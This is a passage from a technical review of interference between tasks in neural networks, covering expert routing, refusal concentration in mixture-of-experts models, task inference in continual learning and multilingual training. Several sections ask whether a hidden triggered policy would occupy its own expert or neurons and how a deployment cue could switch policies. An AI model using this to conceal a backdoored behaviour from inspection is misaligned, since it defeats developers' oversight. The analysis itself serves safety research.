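Developers can also have the task label choose the experts, so that each task always uses the same ones. *Beyond Distillation* (Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a translation model with 32 experts and 533 million parameters. The model covered 30 language pairs, all to or from English. Its encoder read the source sentence and its decoder wrote the translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations; higher is better.

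| How the model chooses experts | Average | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts (142 million parameters) | 20.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| By token | 22.6 | 24.9 | 20.4 |
| By sentence | 19.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| By language pair | 21.4 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| By target language | 22.9 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| By token in the encoder, by target language in the decoder | 23.6 | 26.0 | 21.1 |
| Fixed allocation of experts to tasks | 17.6 | 25.0 | 10.2 |

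The best version of task routing used the task label only in the decoder and scored one point higher than token routing. Kudugunta and colleagues write that all types of task routing did better than token routing, but three of the six they tested had lower averages. The benefit therefore depends on which label the router uses and where. Assigning each task a fixed set of experts did worse than using no experts, mostly because of lower scores on translation from English. When the router learned from the label which experts to use, related tasks could share them.

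With 200 language pairs and 128 experts, routing by task was slightly better than routing by token for translation from English and slightly worse for translation into English. Kudugunta and colleagues suggest that a strict division by task reduces transfer between the languages being translated into English. They recommend narrowing the choice of experts by task and then routing by token. *THOR-MoE* (2025) does this with a predicted task label.

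In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, with a separate expert for each kind in every layer. Each document's label determined its expert, so there was no router to train. The table shows perplexity averaged over the eight kinds, and lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. All three models trained on equal amounts of each kind.

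| Model | 125 million weights per token | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no label | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary model, label as an extra token | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| One expert per kind of text | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |

Separate experts helped the smallest model most and, as with the robot arm, were of little use once the network was large enough. The largest model with experts did slightly worse than an ordinary model, even though it stored 7 billion weights in total. Compared with an ordinary model trained on the data in its original proportions, it was better at predicting product reviews and computer science papers but worse at predicting Reddit comments, news and general web text. Gururangan and colleagues think the domains where it did worse overlap more with the others and so benefit from shared weights.

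They also tested how much of the model's knowledge of each domain was in that domain's expert. In the smallest model, perplexity averaged 18.2 with all the experts available and 28.5 on the domain whose expert they had switched off. A model that had never trained on that domain scored 30.6. Switching off the expert was therefore almost as harmful as never training on the domain, so most of what the model had learned specifically about the domain was in the expert.

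This separation is incomplete even though the designers imposed it. The published sizes imply that all eight domains shared about 70 million of the 125 million weights used for any token, mostly in attention and the token embeddings. Gururangan and colleagues warn that switching off a domain's expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten that domain.

### Whether trained routers divide the work by task

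Nandakumar and colleagues proved that a one-layer model can give each task its own expert. Their tasks consist of sentence templates filled in from a table of facts, such as cities and their countries. Attention separates the template from the fact, and the router uses only the template. The size each expert needs depends on its own task's templates and facts, not on the number of other tasks. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

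They then trained small one-layer models on facts from a public database. With the ordinary loss, or with load balancing added, the router spread each task over many experts. When they added a loss that rewarded the router for sending each task to an assigned expert, most of each task went to that expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so ordinary training did not separate the tasks even though doing so would have barely affected accuracy in this setting.

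Large models trained on ordinary text do not give each topic its own expert either. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predict when the router selects it and had a language model describe each one. They then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one topic would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters.

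Lasy and colleagues found an average of 10.8 feature clusters per expert in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, though they counted only in the deepest layer they tested in each model, and the count depends on how finely the clusters are divided. One expert handled both instructions to C compilers and text about herbs and spices. Across the sources in a large text collection, the router used experts roughly in proportion to the amount of text from each source, so no source had experts to itself. The features in an expert were still somewhat more alike than chance would produce.

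They suggest two reasons for this mixture. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing also spreads the tokens of a single document over many experts, especially when a training batch contains few topics. If the first reason is right, a trigger would probably share an expert with unrelated material and interfere little with it, because the trigger's features rarely occur with most others.

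In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They report that automatic descriptions of most experts score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Lasy and colleagues ran a version of the same method and measured 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their test was harder because only 15% of its examples came from the expert in question, compared with half in the earlier test, where always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Both groups agree that experts do not correspond to broad subjects.

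Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by looking at individual neurons inside the experts. In six models, they ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Even within a single expert, the top neurons tended to differ between domains.

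Experts still leaned towards certain domains. In OLMoE, about 17% of experts contained more than their share of the neurons specific to a given domain, and together contained 72% of them. These experts' share of routing was 13.5 percentage points higher for their domain than for the others. In the other five models, this gap ranged from 3.7 to 26 points. Zhou and colleagues measured the experts that lean most towards each domain, which may be why they found stronger preferences than the roughly proportional routing in RouterInterp.

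Text format also mattered. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers in the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A model can therefore use partly different neurons for exam-like text and ordinary writing, although no one assigned an expert to either.

### How far refusals concentrate in particular experts

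Refusing harmful requests is a policy that depends on the input, so it is a useful test case. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied it in gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts for each token. They compared routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. In gpt-oss-20b, most experts ranked first about equally often on both kinds, but a few ranked first much more often on one kind than the other. Other researchers call these few "safety experts".

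This concentration mostly disappeared when Marbut and colleagues counted all four experts that run for each token. Together the four held an average of 15% of the router's weight, slightly more than the 12.5% they would hold under an even spread. The highest-ranked expert had 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Small differences in score therefore determined which expert ranked first, and all four contributed almost equally to the output.

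Marbut and colleagues also measured the refusal signal in the outputs of individual experts. The best expert they found in any layer had on average 78% of the effect of a whole layer's output on refusals. The figure fell to 54% when they had to pick an expert from the layer where the signal was strongest overall. One expert can therefore carry much of the signal, but the signal also exists in other layers and outside the experts. Experts chosen using routing statistics carried more of the signal than randomly chosen ones in gpt-oss-20b, but not in the other two models.

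Part of the refusal signal reached the output through attention and the residual stream. This part seemed to grow when the conversation began with instructions to be safe. Marbut and colleagues did not test attention separately, but they suggest that it handles refusals prompted by the conversation, while the experts store those learned in training. A trigger in the conversation would also have to reach later tokens through attention, which all the experts share.

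### A second policy without an assigned expert

A second policy is therefore unlikely to have its own expert unless someone deliberately arranges it. The router can in principle send triggered tokens to a separate expert, and researchers have concentrated a triggered behaviour in a few experts when they set out to do so. But ordinary training does little to encourage this. Load balancing discourages rarely used experts, and features that seldom occur together can share an expert with little interference. Refusal, which developers train for on purpose, was not confined to one expert either.

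A second policy could still use mostly its own neurons within shared experts, as different domains did in Zhou and colleagues' models. That would limit interference without leaving an expert conspicuously idle until the trigger appears. But these studies examined common topics and refusals, so they do not show which experts or neurons a rare triggered policy would use.

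## When no label says which task it is

In most of the designs so far, someone tells the network which task it faces. Masse and colleagues chose the mask for each shuffle of the pixels, and the user of a hypernetwork picks a stored embedding. In ordinary use, often no one does this. The network then has to infer the task from the input, or find a rule that doesn't require identifying the task.

The usual classification of these situations comes from van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. They illustrate three settings with split MNIST, whose five tasks each require telling two handwritten digits apart:

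- **Label given.** The network knows, for example, that the digit is a 0 or a 1, and has to decide which.
- **Label absent and not part of the answer.** The network has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. The pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, so the question is whether the digit is even or odd.
- **Label absent and part of the answer.** The network has to decide which of the ten digits it is, which also settles the task.

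The table gives average percentage accuracy on split MNIST. All the methods except joint training learned the five tasks in sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues copied the set-up of van de Ven and Tolias, so their hypernetwork's figures can be compared with the others.

| Method | Label given | Even or odd | Which digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
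| Synaptic intelligence | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
| Hypernetwork, guessing the task | 99.79 | 87.01 | 69.48 |
| Generative replay | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

Joint training lost less than two points without the label, so a network can infer the task from these images if it trains on all of them together. Sequential training lost much more accuracy without the label. The two stabilization methods scored about 20% in the last column, which is what a network would score if it classified only the last pair of digits correctly. Random gating needs the label, so it does not apply to the last two columns.

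Requiring a network to identify the task can reduce accuracy more than withholding the task label. On ten versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled differently, elastic weight consolidation scored 94.7% with the task label. Without the label, it scored 94.3% when the network only had to identify the digit and 25.0% when it also had to identify the shuffle.

### How often the network identifies the task

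The hypernetwork of von Oswald and colleagues generates different weights for each task. When no label gave the task, they ran each image through all five generated networks and kept the most confident answer. They measured confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67.

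Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two parts. If every input belongs to exactly one task, then

P(class j of task k | input) = P(class j | input, task k) × P(task k | input)

The first factor is the within-task probability, and the second is the task-identification probability. If a network assigns 70% to the right pair of digits and 99% to the right digit within that pair, it assigns that digit 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69%, overall. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is the sum of a within-task loss and a task-identification loss. Kim and colleagues prove that the total can be low only if both losses are low.

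By the same relation, the hypernetwork identified the task on an estimated 70% of images, which is the ratio of its accuracy without the label (69.48%) to its accuracy with it (99.79%). The estimate is tight because the network made a mistake within the right pair on only 0.21% of images.

The estimate also predicts the accuracy at telling even digits from odd ones. The network identifies the right task for about 70% of images and is almost always correct on those. For the other 30% it uses weights from the wrong task, which have a 50% chance of giving the right answer if they are uninformative. This gives 70% + 15% = 85%, compared with the 87% that von Oswald and colleagues report. The extra 2 points may come from overlap between the tasks, since some weights generated for later pairs also separated the first pair correctly. The even-or-odd network also differed slightly, with a single shared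 output layer, and may have identified the task at a somewhat different rate.

On ten shuffles of MNIST, the hypernetwork scored 97.57% when given the task label and 91.75% when it had to identify the shuffle as well as the digit, so it identified the shuffle correctly for about 94% of images. A wrong guess about the shuffle should still give the right digit a tenth of the time, so accuracy on the digit alone should be about 92.3%, close to the reported 92.80%. Shuffles are easier to tell apart than pairs of digits because an image from the wrong shuffle looks like noise to the network.

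Identifying the task is harder with photographs. The table applies the same division to results from Kim and colleagues, who combined the learned masks of Serrà and colleagues with CSI, a training method for detecting inputs that don't belong to a task. The last column shows the share of images whose task the network identified without the task label, out of those it classified correctly with the label.

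| Test and method | Label given | Label absent, class required | Task identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks, masks | 96.7 | 62.7 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks, masks and CSI | 98.7 | 87.8 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, masks | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, masks and CSI | 92.0 | 63.3 | 69% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, masks | 85.0 | 25.6 | 30% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, masks and CSI | 94.3 | 54.6 | 58% |

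Splitting CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of 10 barely changed accuracy when the task label was given, but made the task much harder to identify without it. The masks had largely prevented forgetting, so most of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong task.

### What a wrong guess costs

In the toy problem from the first section, the right answer is x in context A and −x in context B, and x has mean zero and variance one. Suppose a network infers the context and is wrong with probability e. If it outputs the answer for the inferred context, a wrong inference gives an answer with the wrong sign and a squared error of 4x², which averages 4. The expected squared error is therefore 4e.

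The network can reduce this cost by hedging. If it guesses context A, it can predict sx, with a slope s between 0 and 1. The error is (1 − s)² when the guess is right and (1 + s)² when it is wrong, so the expected cost is

(1 − e)(1 − s)² + e(1 + s)²

This is lowest at s = 1 − 2e, where it equals 4e(1 − e).

| Chance of a wrong guess, e | Cost of acting on the guess | Best slope | Cost of hedging |
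|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.0396 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Hedging reduces the loss very little when the guess is reliable. When the guess is no better than chance, hedging means always answering zero, which is the best a network without any label could do. Acting on the guess gives a higher loss than always answering zero once the error rate e exceeds 0.25. At the hypernetwork's 30% error rate on split MNIST, the loss in this problem would be 1.2 for acting on the guess and 0.84 for hedging.

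The loss is lower still if the network can tell which of its guesses are doubtful. Suppose it is certain on 80% of inputs and has a 50% chance of being right on the other 20%. It is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but hedging only on the doubtful inputs gives a loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, compared with 0.36 if every guess is equally uncertain. This only works if the network's confidence is well calibrated.

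### Inferring the task from confidence

The entropy method takes one pass through the network per task, which is slow with thousands of tasks. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues found a faster way in *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020). Their network has random weights that never change. For each task, training only chooses which weights to keep, setting the rest to zero, and this choice is the task's supermask. Later training can't overwrite an earlier task, because it changes neither the weights nor the earlier masks.

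When the label is given, the masks work well even on photographs. On 100 tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, they reached 88.7% accuracy and took up about 101 megabytes, while separate networks reached 92.6% and took up 10.2 gigabytes.

Without the label, the method applies all k masks at once, each with a strength αᵢ that starts at 1/k:

output = f(x, W × (α₁M₁ + … + αₖMₖ))

W is the fixed weights, and Mᵢ is mask i, with a 1 for each weight it keeps and a 0 for the rest. The method computes how fast the entropy of the output would fall if each coefficient αᵢ increased, and chooses the mask with the fastest fall. The derivative for mask i is a sum over the weights that mask i keeps, so one backward pass is enough to compute all k derivatives.

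A slower version discards the less promising half of the masks, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. It takes three rounds for eight tasks and about twelve for 2,500 tasks, whereas trying every mask for 2,500 tasks would take 2,500 passes.

After 250 shuffles of MNIST, the single-step version reached 94.9% accuracy, although it had to identify both the shuffle and the digit from one image at a time. A version of elastic weight consolidation scored 33.9% in the same setting after only ten shuffles. Wortsman and colleagues extended the sequence to 2,500 shuffles, giving 25,000 possible answers.

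Adding output units that no class uses also improved the guesses. Training on each task lowers these units' activity on that task's images. The activity stays low under the right mask, but the wrong masks were never trained to keep it low on those images. The units' activity therefore provides evidence about the task that doesn't depend on confidence among the real classes.

Similar tasks take more images to tell apart. For digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, Wortsman and colleagues used the halving method on 128 images from the same task at once. They also report that task inference fails when the network is overconfident with the wrong mask. Kim and colleagues confirmed this weakness on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. With one image at a time, the single-step method reached 50.2% accuracy, while taking the highest output across all the masks reached 62.6%. The hypernetwork's entropy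 method also did worse than this rule, at 49.3% against 53.4%.

### Comparing one task with the others

Confidence is an indirect measure of whether an input belongs to a task. A network trained only to tell 0 from 1 may be confident that a 7 is a 1. Kim and colleagues prove that good task identification and good detection of inputs from outside each task imply each other. CSI trains this detection directly by treating rotated copies of a task's images as outside inputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, CSI raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, from 41.1% to 63.3%, mostly by improving task identification.

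Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that identifying an image's task requires comparing how closely the image resembles each task. In one of their examples, task A produces numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other tasks produce numbers with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The number 0 is the most typical output of task A, but it is ten times as likely to come from the other tasks. The number 1 is less typical of task A but almost certainly comes from it.

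Their method therefore estimates the ratio between the likelihood of an image under task t and its likelihood under all the others. It works with the features that the network computes, in these steps:

1. Measure how close the image's features are to the nearest class centre of task t.
2. Measure how far they are from stored images of the other tasks.
3. Add the two measures, suitably scaled, to get a score for the task.
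4. Combine this score with the network's highest output for any class of task t.
5. Turn the scores for all tasks into probabilities, and multiply each by the within-task probability of each class.

The experiments used a pre-trained image model with small trainable adapters, protected by the masks of Serrà and colleagues. Over five sequences of photograph tasks, the masks alone averaged 63.4%. Adding the likelihood ratio raised this to 71.3%, and the full method reached 76.2%. Joint training reached 81.3%, so the full method closed about 70% of the gap. With a model pre-trained on all of ImageNet, the gap was two points, but that model had already learned classes similar or identical to the test classes. The papers by Lin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues share a senior author, Bing Liu, and both compare their own methods with competing ones.

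A generative model can estimate the likelihoods without stored images. *Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling* (Xing and Yau, 2025) trains one model to represent the distribution of inputs for each class of each task. The model can then estimate a new input's class and task from how likely the input is under each distribution. Xing and Yau report better results than existing methods on natural images and biomedical data.

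### Computation for each input

The table lists the computation each method needs to infer the task and classify one input when there are k tasks. The accuracy figures come from different tests and are not comparable.

| Method | Computation for each input | Accuracy without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | One pass per task | 69.5% (which digit, split MNIST) |
| One gradient step over combined supermasks | One pass forward and one back, then one with the chosen mask | 94.9% (digit and shuffle, 250 shuffles) |
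| Halving the set of supermasks | About log₂ k rounds of forward and backward passes | – |
| Separate task classifier | One pass through the classifier and one through the chosen network | 94.4% (even or odd, split MNIST) |
| Likelihood ratio | One pass per task, plus comparison with stored images | 76.2% (photographs) |
| Likelihood under each class | One evaluation per class of every task | – |

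In another method from von Oswald and colleagues, a separate classifier learns to predict the task directly from the image, and its prediction selects the embedding for the hypernetwork. This raised accuracy on even or odd from 87.0% to 94.4%, which implies that the classifier identified the task correctly for just under 90% of images. On ten shuffles the method reached 97.58%, the same as the hypernetwork given the task label. The computation for each input stays almost constant as tasks are added, but training requires examples of earlier tasks.

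A network can also avoid having to identify the task by using the same weights for every task. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes*, add all the tasks' low-rank updates to a pre-trained image model, each with its own trainable strength. The model then needs only one pass, whereas the earlier HiDe-Prompt method first infers the task and then applies parameters specific to it. On CIFAR-100 split into tasks, they report 6.35% higher accuracy than the previous method.

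Merging the updates brings back the risk of interference. Ling and colleagues found that the weights most important to earlier tasks changed notably even when training kept the updates at right angles. They suggest that a low-rank update represents too little of the original weight matrix, so keeping the updates at right angles does not fully protect it. Their method therefore also freezes the weight matrices that mattered most for earlier tasks.

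### The training signal

Most of these methods have trouble because sequential training shows the network examples from only one task at a time. A network learning to tell 0 from 1 receives no examples of 6, so nothing in its loss penalises a confident answer when it later receives a 6.

A task classifier needs examples from at least two tasks to learn to tell them apart, and replay supplies the examples from earlier tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their classifier on generated images of earlier tasks mixed with real images of the current one. Lin and colleagues stored images from earlier tasks and gave each task's classifier an extra class for them. They kept 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for each of the other datasets. Halving these numbers lowered average accuracy only from 76.2% to 75.6%.

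Von Oswald and colleagues got their best result on the even-or-odd problem, 98.0%, from replay with a hypernetwork, where one classifier handles every task without inferring which one applies. Joint training reached 98.4%. When one rule covers every task, as it does here, examples of all the tasks can be more useful than a good guess about the current task.

Kim and colleagues point out that replay still trains the tasks unevenly. The first task's classifier trains before the later tasks arrive, so it can't learn how its images differ from theirs. They later corrected part of this by using a few stored images to put the outputs for different tasks on the same scale, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks from 54.6% to 58.0%.

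The label can also be missing during training. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on shuffled MNIST, with 1,000 batches from each shuffle. Every 100 batches, their method checked whether any existing mask reduced the entropy clearly more than the others. If none did, it started a new mask. For most of the 2,500 shuffles, accuracy was comparable to that of training with labels, but it fell at the end, when the method reached its limit of 2,500 masks.

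Van de Ven and Tolias originally defined the three settings for training with clear boundaries between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues note that later work extended the settings to training without such boundaries.

### Identical observations with different goals

All of these methods need the input to contain some evidence about the task. Kim and colleagues assume that no input belongs to two tasks. The two-digit images of Kessler and colleagues break this assumption because both tasks used the same images, so the likelihood ratio between the tasks is 1 for every image. If the tasks are equally common, no method can identify the task from the image more than half the time.

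A network can avoid this problem by luck if its tasks have different inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network without a task label on three functions, including x + 3 for x between −4 and −2, and 2x² − 1 for x between −1 and 1. They note that joint training succeeded only because the input ranges did not overlap. If both functions applied at x = 0, the correct answers would be 3 and −1. With the two tasks equally common, the best single answer would be 1, with a squared error of 4.

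When the inputs from two contexts partly overlap, the limit falls between these extremes. Suppose context A produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, and context B produces numbers spread evenly between 1 and 3. Half of the inputs from each context fall between 1 and 2, where the network can identify the context no better than chance. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 25%.

More observations from the same task help if each one carries some evidence. Ten independent images that each favour the right task by two to one together favour it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one. This is why a batch of 128 images helped with slightly rotated digits. If each image favours neither task, the ratio stays at one to one, and the network needs another kind of evidence, such as an instruction or feedback on its answers.

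The same limit applies to a hidden policy. A model can switch policies in real use only if something in its input there differs from its input in training and testing. A rare phrase can identify the context almost as reliably as a label, but a deployment cue may be ambiguous, and then the error rate e matters. Training on examples with and without a trigger teaches a model to tell the two apart. If a deployment cue never occurs in training, the model has to recognise it from other things it has learned.

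## Language models that read the task from the prompt, at different sizes

A task label can also be text in a language model's prompt, such as a tag, an instruction or an example. Training has to teach the model how that text should change its behaviour. Most models use the same weights for every task, and how much the tasks interfere depends on the model's size, the amount of data for each task and the training method.

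### Translation models of four sizes

Translation is a good test case because a model trained on a single language pair can serve as the baseline. In 2022, Shaham and colleagues trained models of 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, which differed in width but not in number of layers. Their data paired English with 15 languages, from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. These models are very small by current standards, but few later experiments isolate the effect of size so well.

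In the main experiment, all 15.2 million English-Spanish pairs stayed in the training data while the other languages grew from 1.9 million pairs to 122 million, so Spanish fell from 89% of the data to 11%. When Spanish made up one fifth of the data, interference had disappeared at 176 million parameters (see the first section). Across the full range, adding other languages made interference worse in the two small models, while the larger ones could benefit from a lot of extra data.

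A second run used only a quarter of the Spanish data. The largest model was trained on 32 times as much data in other languages as in Spanish, so Spanish made up about 3% of its training data. Its loss on Spanish was still more than 10% lower than that of a model of the same size trained only on Spanish. A rare task can therefore benefit from sharing a network with other tasks if the network is large enough.

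The effect of model size depended on the amount of Spanish data. The 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs switched from synergy to interference at the same point as the 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million. Both had about 11.6 parameters per Spanish pair. A model large enough for one collection of text may therefore be too small for a bigger one.

Tasks that translate into English interfered with each other much less. Interference hurt only the smallest model, and only when the total data far exceeded its capacity. Every task in this direction has the same output language, which probably lets the tasks share more.

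Shaham and colleagues also split a fixed amount of other-language data among one, four or 14 languages. Using more languages helped slightly when Spanish had only 118,000 pairs, and made little difference when it had plenty. They suggest that a model trained on one common and one very rare language gains little from using the tag that names the language. If so, a model may fail to use a context signal that rarely changes during training, as happened in the networks that learned one task per block.

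### Choosing how often each language appears

Developers can change each language's share of training without changing the data or the model. The usual method draws examples with probability

P(language) ∝ (language's share of the data)^(1/T)

where T is the sampling temperature. T = 1 keeps the original proportions, and higher values give rare languages more weight. Czech has about 332 times as many sentence pairs as Gujarati. At T = 1, the model therefore sees Czech 332 times as often, at T = 2 about 18 times as often, and at T = 5 about three times as often.

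Earlier work had mostly used a temperature of T = 5. Shaham and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 on three mixtures of languages. In the two small models, raising T from 1 to 4 usually helped the rare languages and hurt the common ones. The two larger models got worse from T = 3 upwards, and T = 1 or 2 was often better than 5 for both common and rare languages. Shaham and colleagues suggest that a badly chosen temperature caused some earlier reports of severe interference.

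### Language models trained on many languages

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) did 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, which learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text. The context signal is the language the text is written in.

Their transfer score compares two models of 2 billion parameters. One trains on the target language alone for d = 42 billion tokens. The other trains on an equal mixture of the target language and a second one, and needs D tokens in total to reach the same loss. The score is

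(2d − D) / d

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on 42 billion in the target language, the same as the other model, and the score is 0. If it needs 100.8 billion, the score is −0.4, meaning the second language has slowed its learning.

Transfer scores averaged −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language considered. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 languages. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals, so the averages are more reliable than the score for any single estimated pair.

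The scores look worse than Shaham and colleagues' results, even though these models are almost three times the size of the largest in that study. Part of the difference may come from measuring the scores in tokens, because loss falls slowly late in training and a small difference in loss takes many tokens to make up. If the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to D^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens, the 20% extra tokens behind a score of −0.4 would lower that part by only about 5%. The models were also trained on 21 target-language tokens per parameter, which may be a lot of data for their size.

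Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of model size by adding languages and comparing the loss on each with that of a monolingual model of the same size. Adding languages raised the loss, but by less in larger models. They fixed the training data at 25 billion tokens for this comparison. If that total covers all the languages, each one gets less text as more are added, so part of the increase in loss comes from the smaller amount of text.

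They also fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and an effective amount of data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(effective data)^β

E is the loss that training cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The effective data is the amount of text in the target language plus the amount in other languages multiplied by fitted weights. This version explained 89% of the variation in loss among the largest multilingual models, which were left out of the fit. A version that counted only text in the target language did worse on those models than guessing their average loss.

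### An interference matrix for 83 languages

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, studied much smaller networks. They trained one model for each of 83 languages and one for each of the 3,403 pairs. The models were two-layer encoders, which learn by filling in missing words. The researchers kept the models this small to make the experiment feasible and to amplify the interference between languages.

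They used the same relative-loss measure as Shaham and colleagues, with the single-language models as the baseline. Every pairing harmed the language under test, except that Bosnian gained slightly from Croatian. The harm also differed by direction. For example, pairing Welsh with other languages harmed them little but harmed Welsh a lot.

Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, but languages from the same family did not. Longpre and colleagues also found that script matters, but they found that family matters too and that most pairs affected each other about equally in both directions. The experiments differ in model size, training objective and amount of data, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

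All the small encoders trained for 10,000 steps, so a bilingual model probably got about half as much training in each language as a monolingual one. This may explain part of the harm seen in almost all cases. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem in their transfer score by giving the bilingual model twice as many tokens.

Alastruey and colleagues then trained 24-layer models on 20 times as many sentences per language. They paired each of three languages with four partners, two mild and two harmful according to the matrix. The table shows percentage accuracy at classifying short requests by intent or by general scenario.

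| Language and test | Trained alone | Mild partners | Harmful partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, intent | 45.78 | 42.69 | 40.20 |
| Greek, scenario | 49.17 | 44.11 | 40.25 |
| Burmese, intent | 52.89 | 50.97 | 50.21 |
| Burmese, scenario | 56.72 | 54.78 | 53.97 |
| Dutch, intent | 44.56 | 43.50 | 41.55 |
| Dutch, scenario | 48.02 | 40.70 | 40.00 |

The partners that did more harm in the two-layer models also did more harm in the larger ones. Even the mild partners lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points, so greater depth did not remove the interference. The experiment cannot show how much depth reduced it, because the amount of data, the length of training and the test also changed.

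### Instructions as task labels

A language tag can only select a task that the model has trained on, but an instruction such as "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" can also describe a new one. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote about 60 existing datasets as instructions and trained a language model, FLAN, on them. They tested it on whole types of task that they had held out of training.

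Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on the held-out tasks in models of about 100 billion parameters, but reduced it in models of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity, while larger models had room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

Later work lowered this threshold. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues got clear gains on held-out tasks from an 11-billion-parameter model. They thought a different pre-training method and more varied prompts explained the difference from FLAN. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues used more than 1,800 tasks and improved models as small as 80 million parameters, as well as an 8-billion-parameter model of the same general type as FLAN,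 so size alone did not cause the early failure.

These comparisons use the model before instruction tuning as the baseline, so they show whether tuning on many tasks helps with new ones. They don't show whether a model tuned on all the tasks does worse on each than a model tuned on that task alone.

### Why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning interfere differently

Zhu and colleagues made the comparison with separately trained models. As the first section described, they found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse when trained on four subjects in turn with supervised fine-tuning, but improved when trained on them with reinforcement learning. They explain the difference using the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, the quantity that defines conflicting gradients.

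Let S be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability the model gives an answer. Moving the weights along S makes that answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning follows S for answers that someone else wrote. The inner product of the gradients for tasks i and j is therefore an average of Sᵢ·Sⱼ, and its size is at most MᵢMⱼ, where Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the typical lengths of S on the two tasks.

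In the reinforcement-learning method they analysed, GRPO, the model writes G answers to the same prompt. Each answer k gets an advantage Aₖ, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update follows the average of AₖSₖ. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Split each Sₖ into the group's average gradient and a remainder δₖ.
2. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the average gradient cancels out.
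3. The update is then the average of Aₖδₖ, and the inner product for two tasks is at most VᵢVⱼ, where V is the typical length of the remainders.

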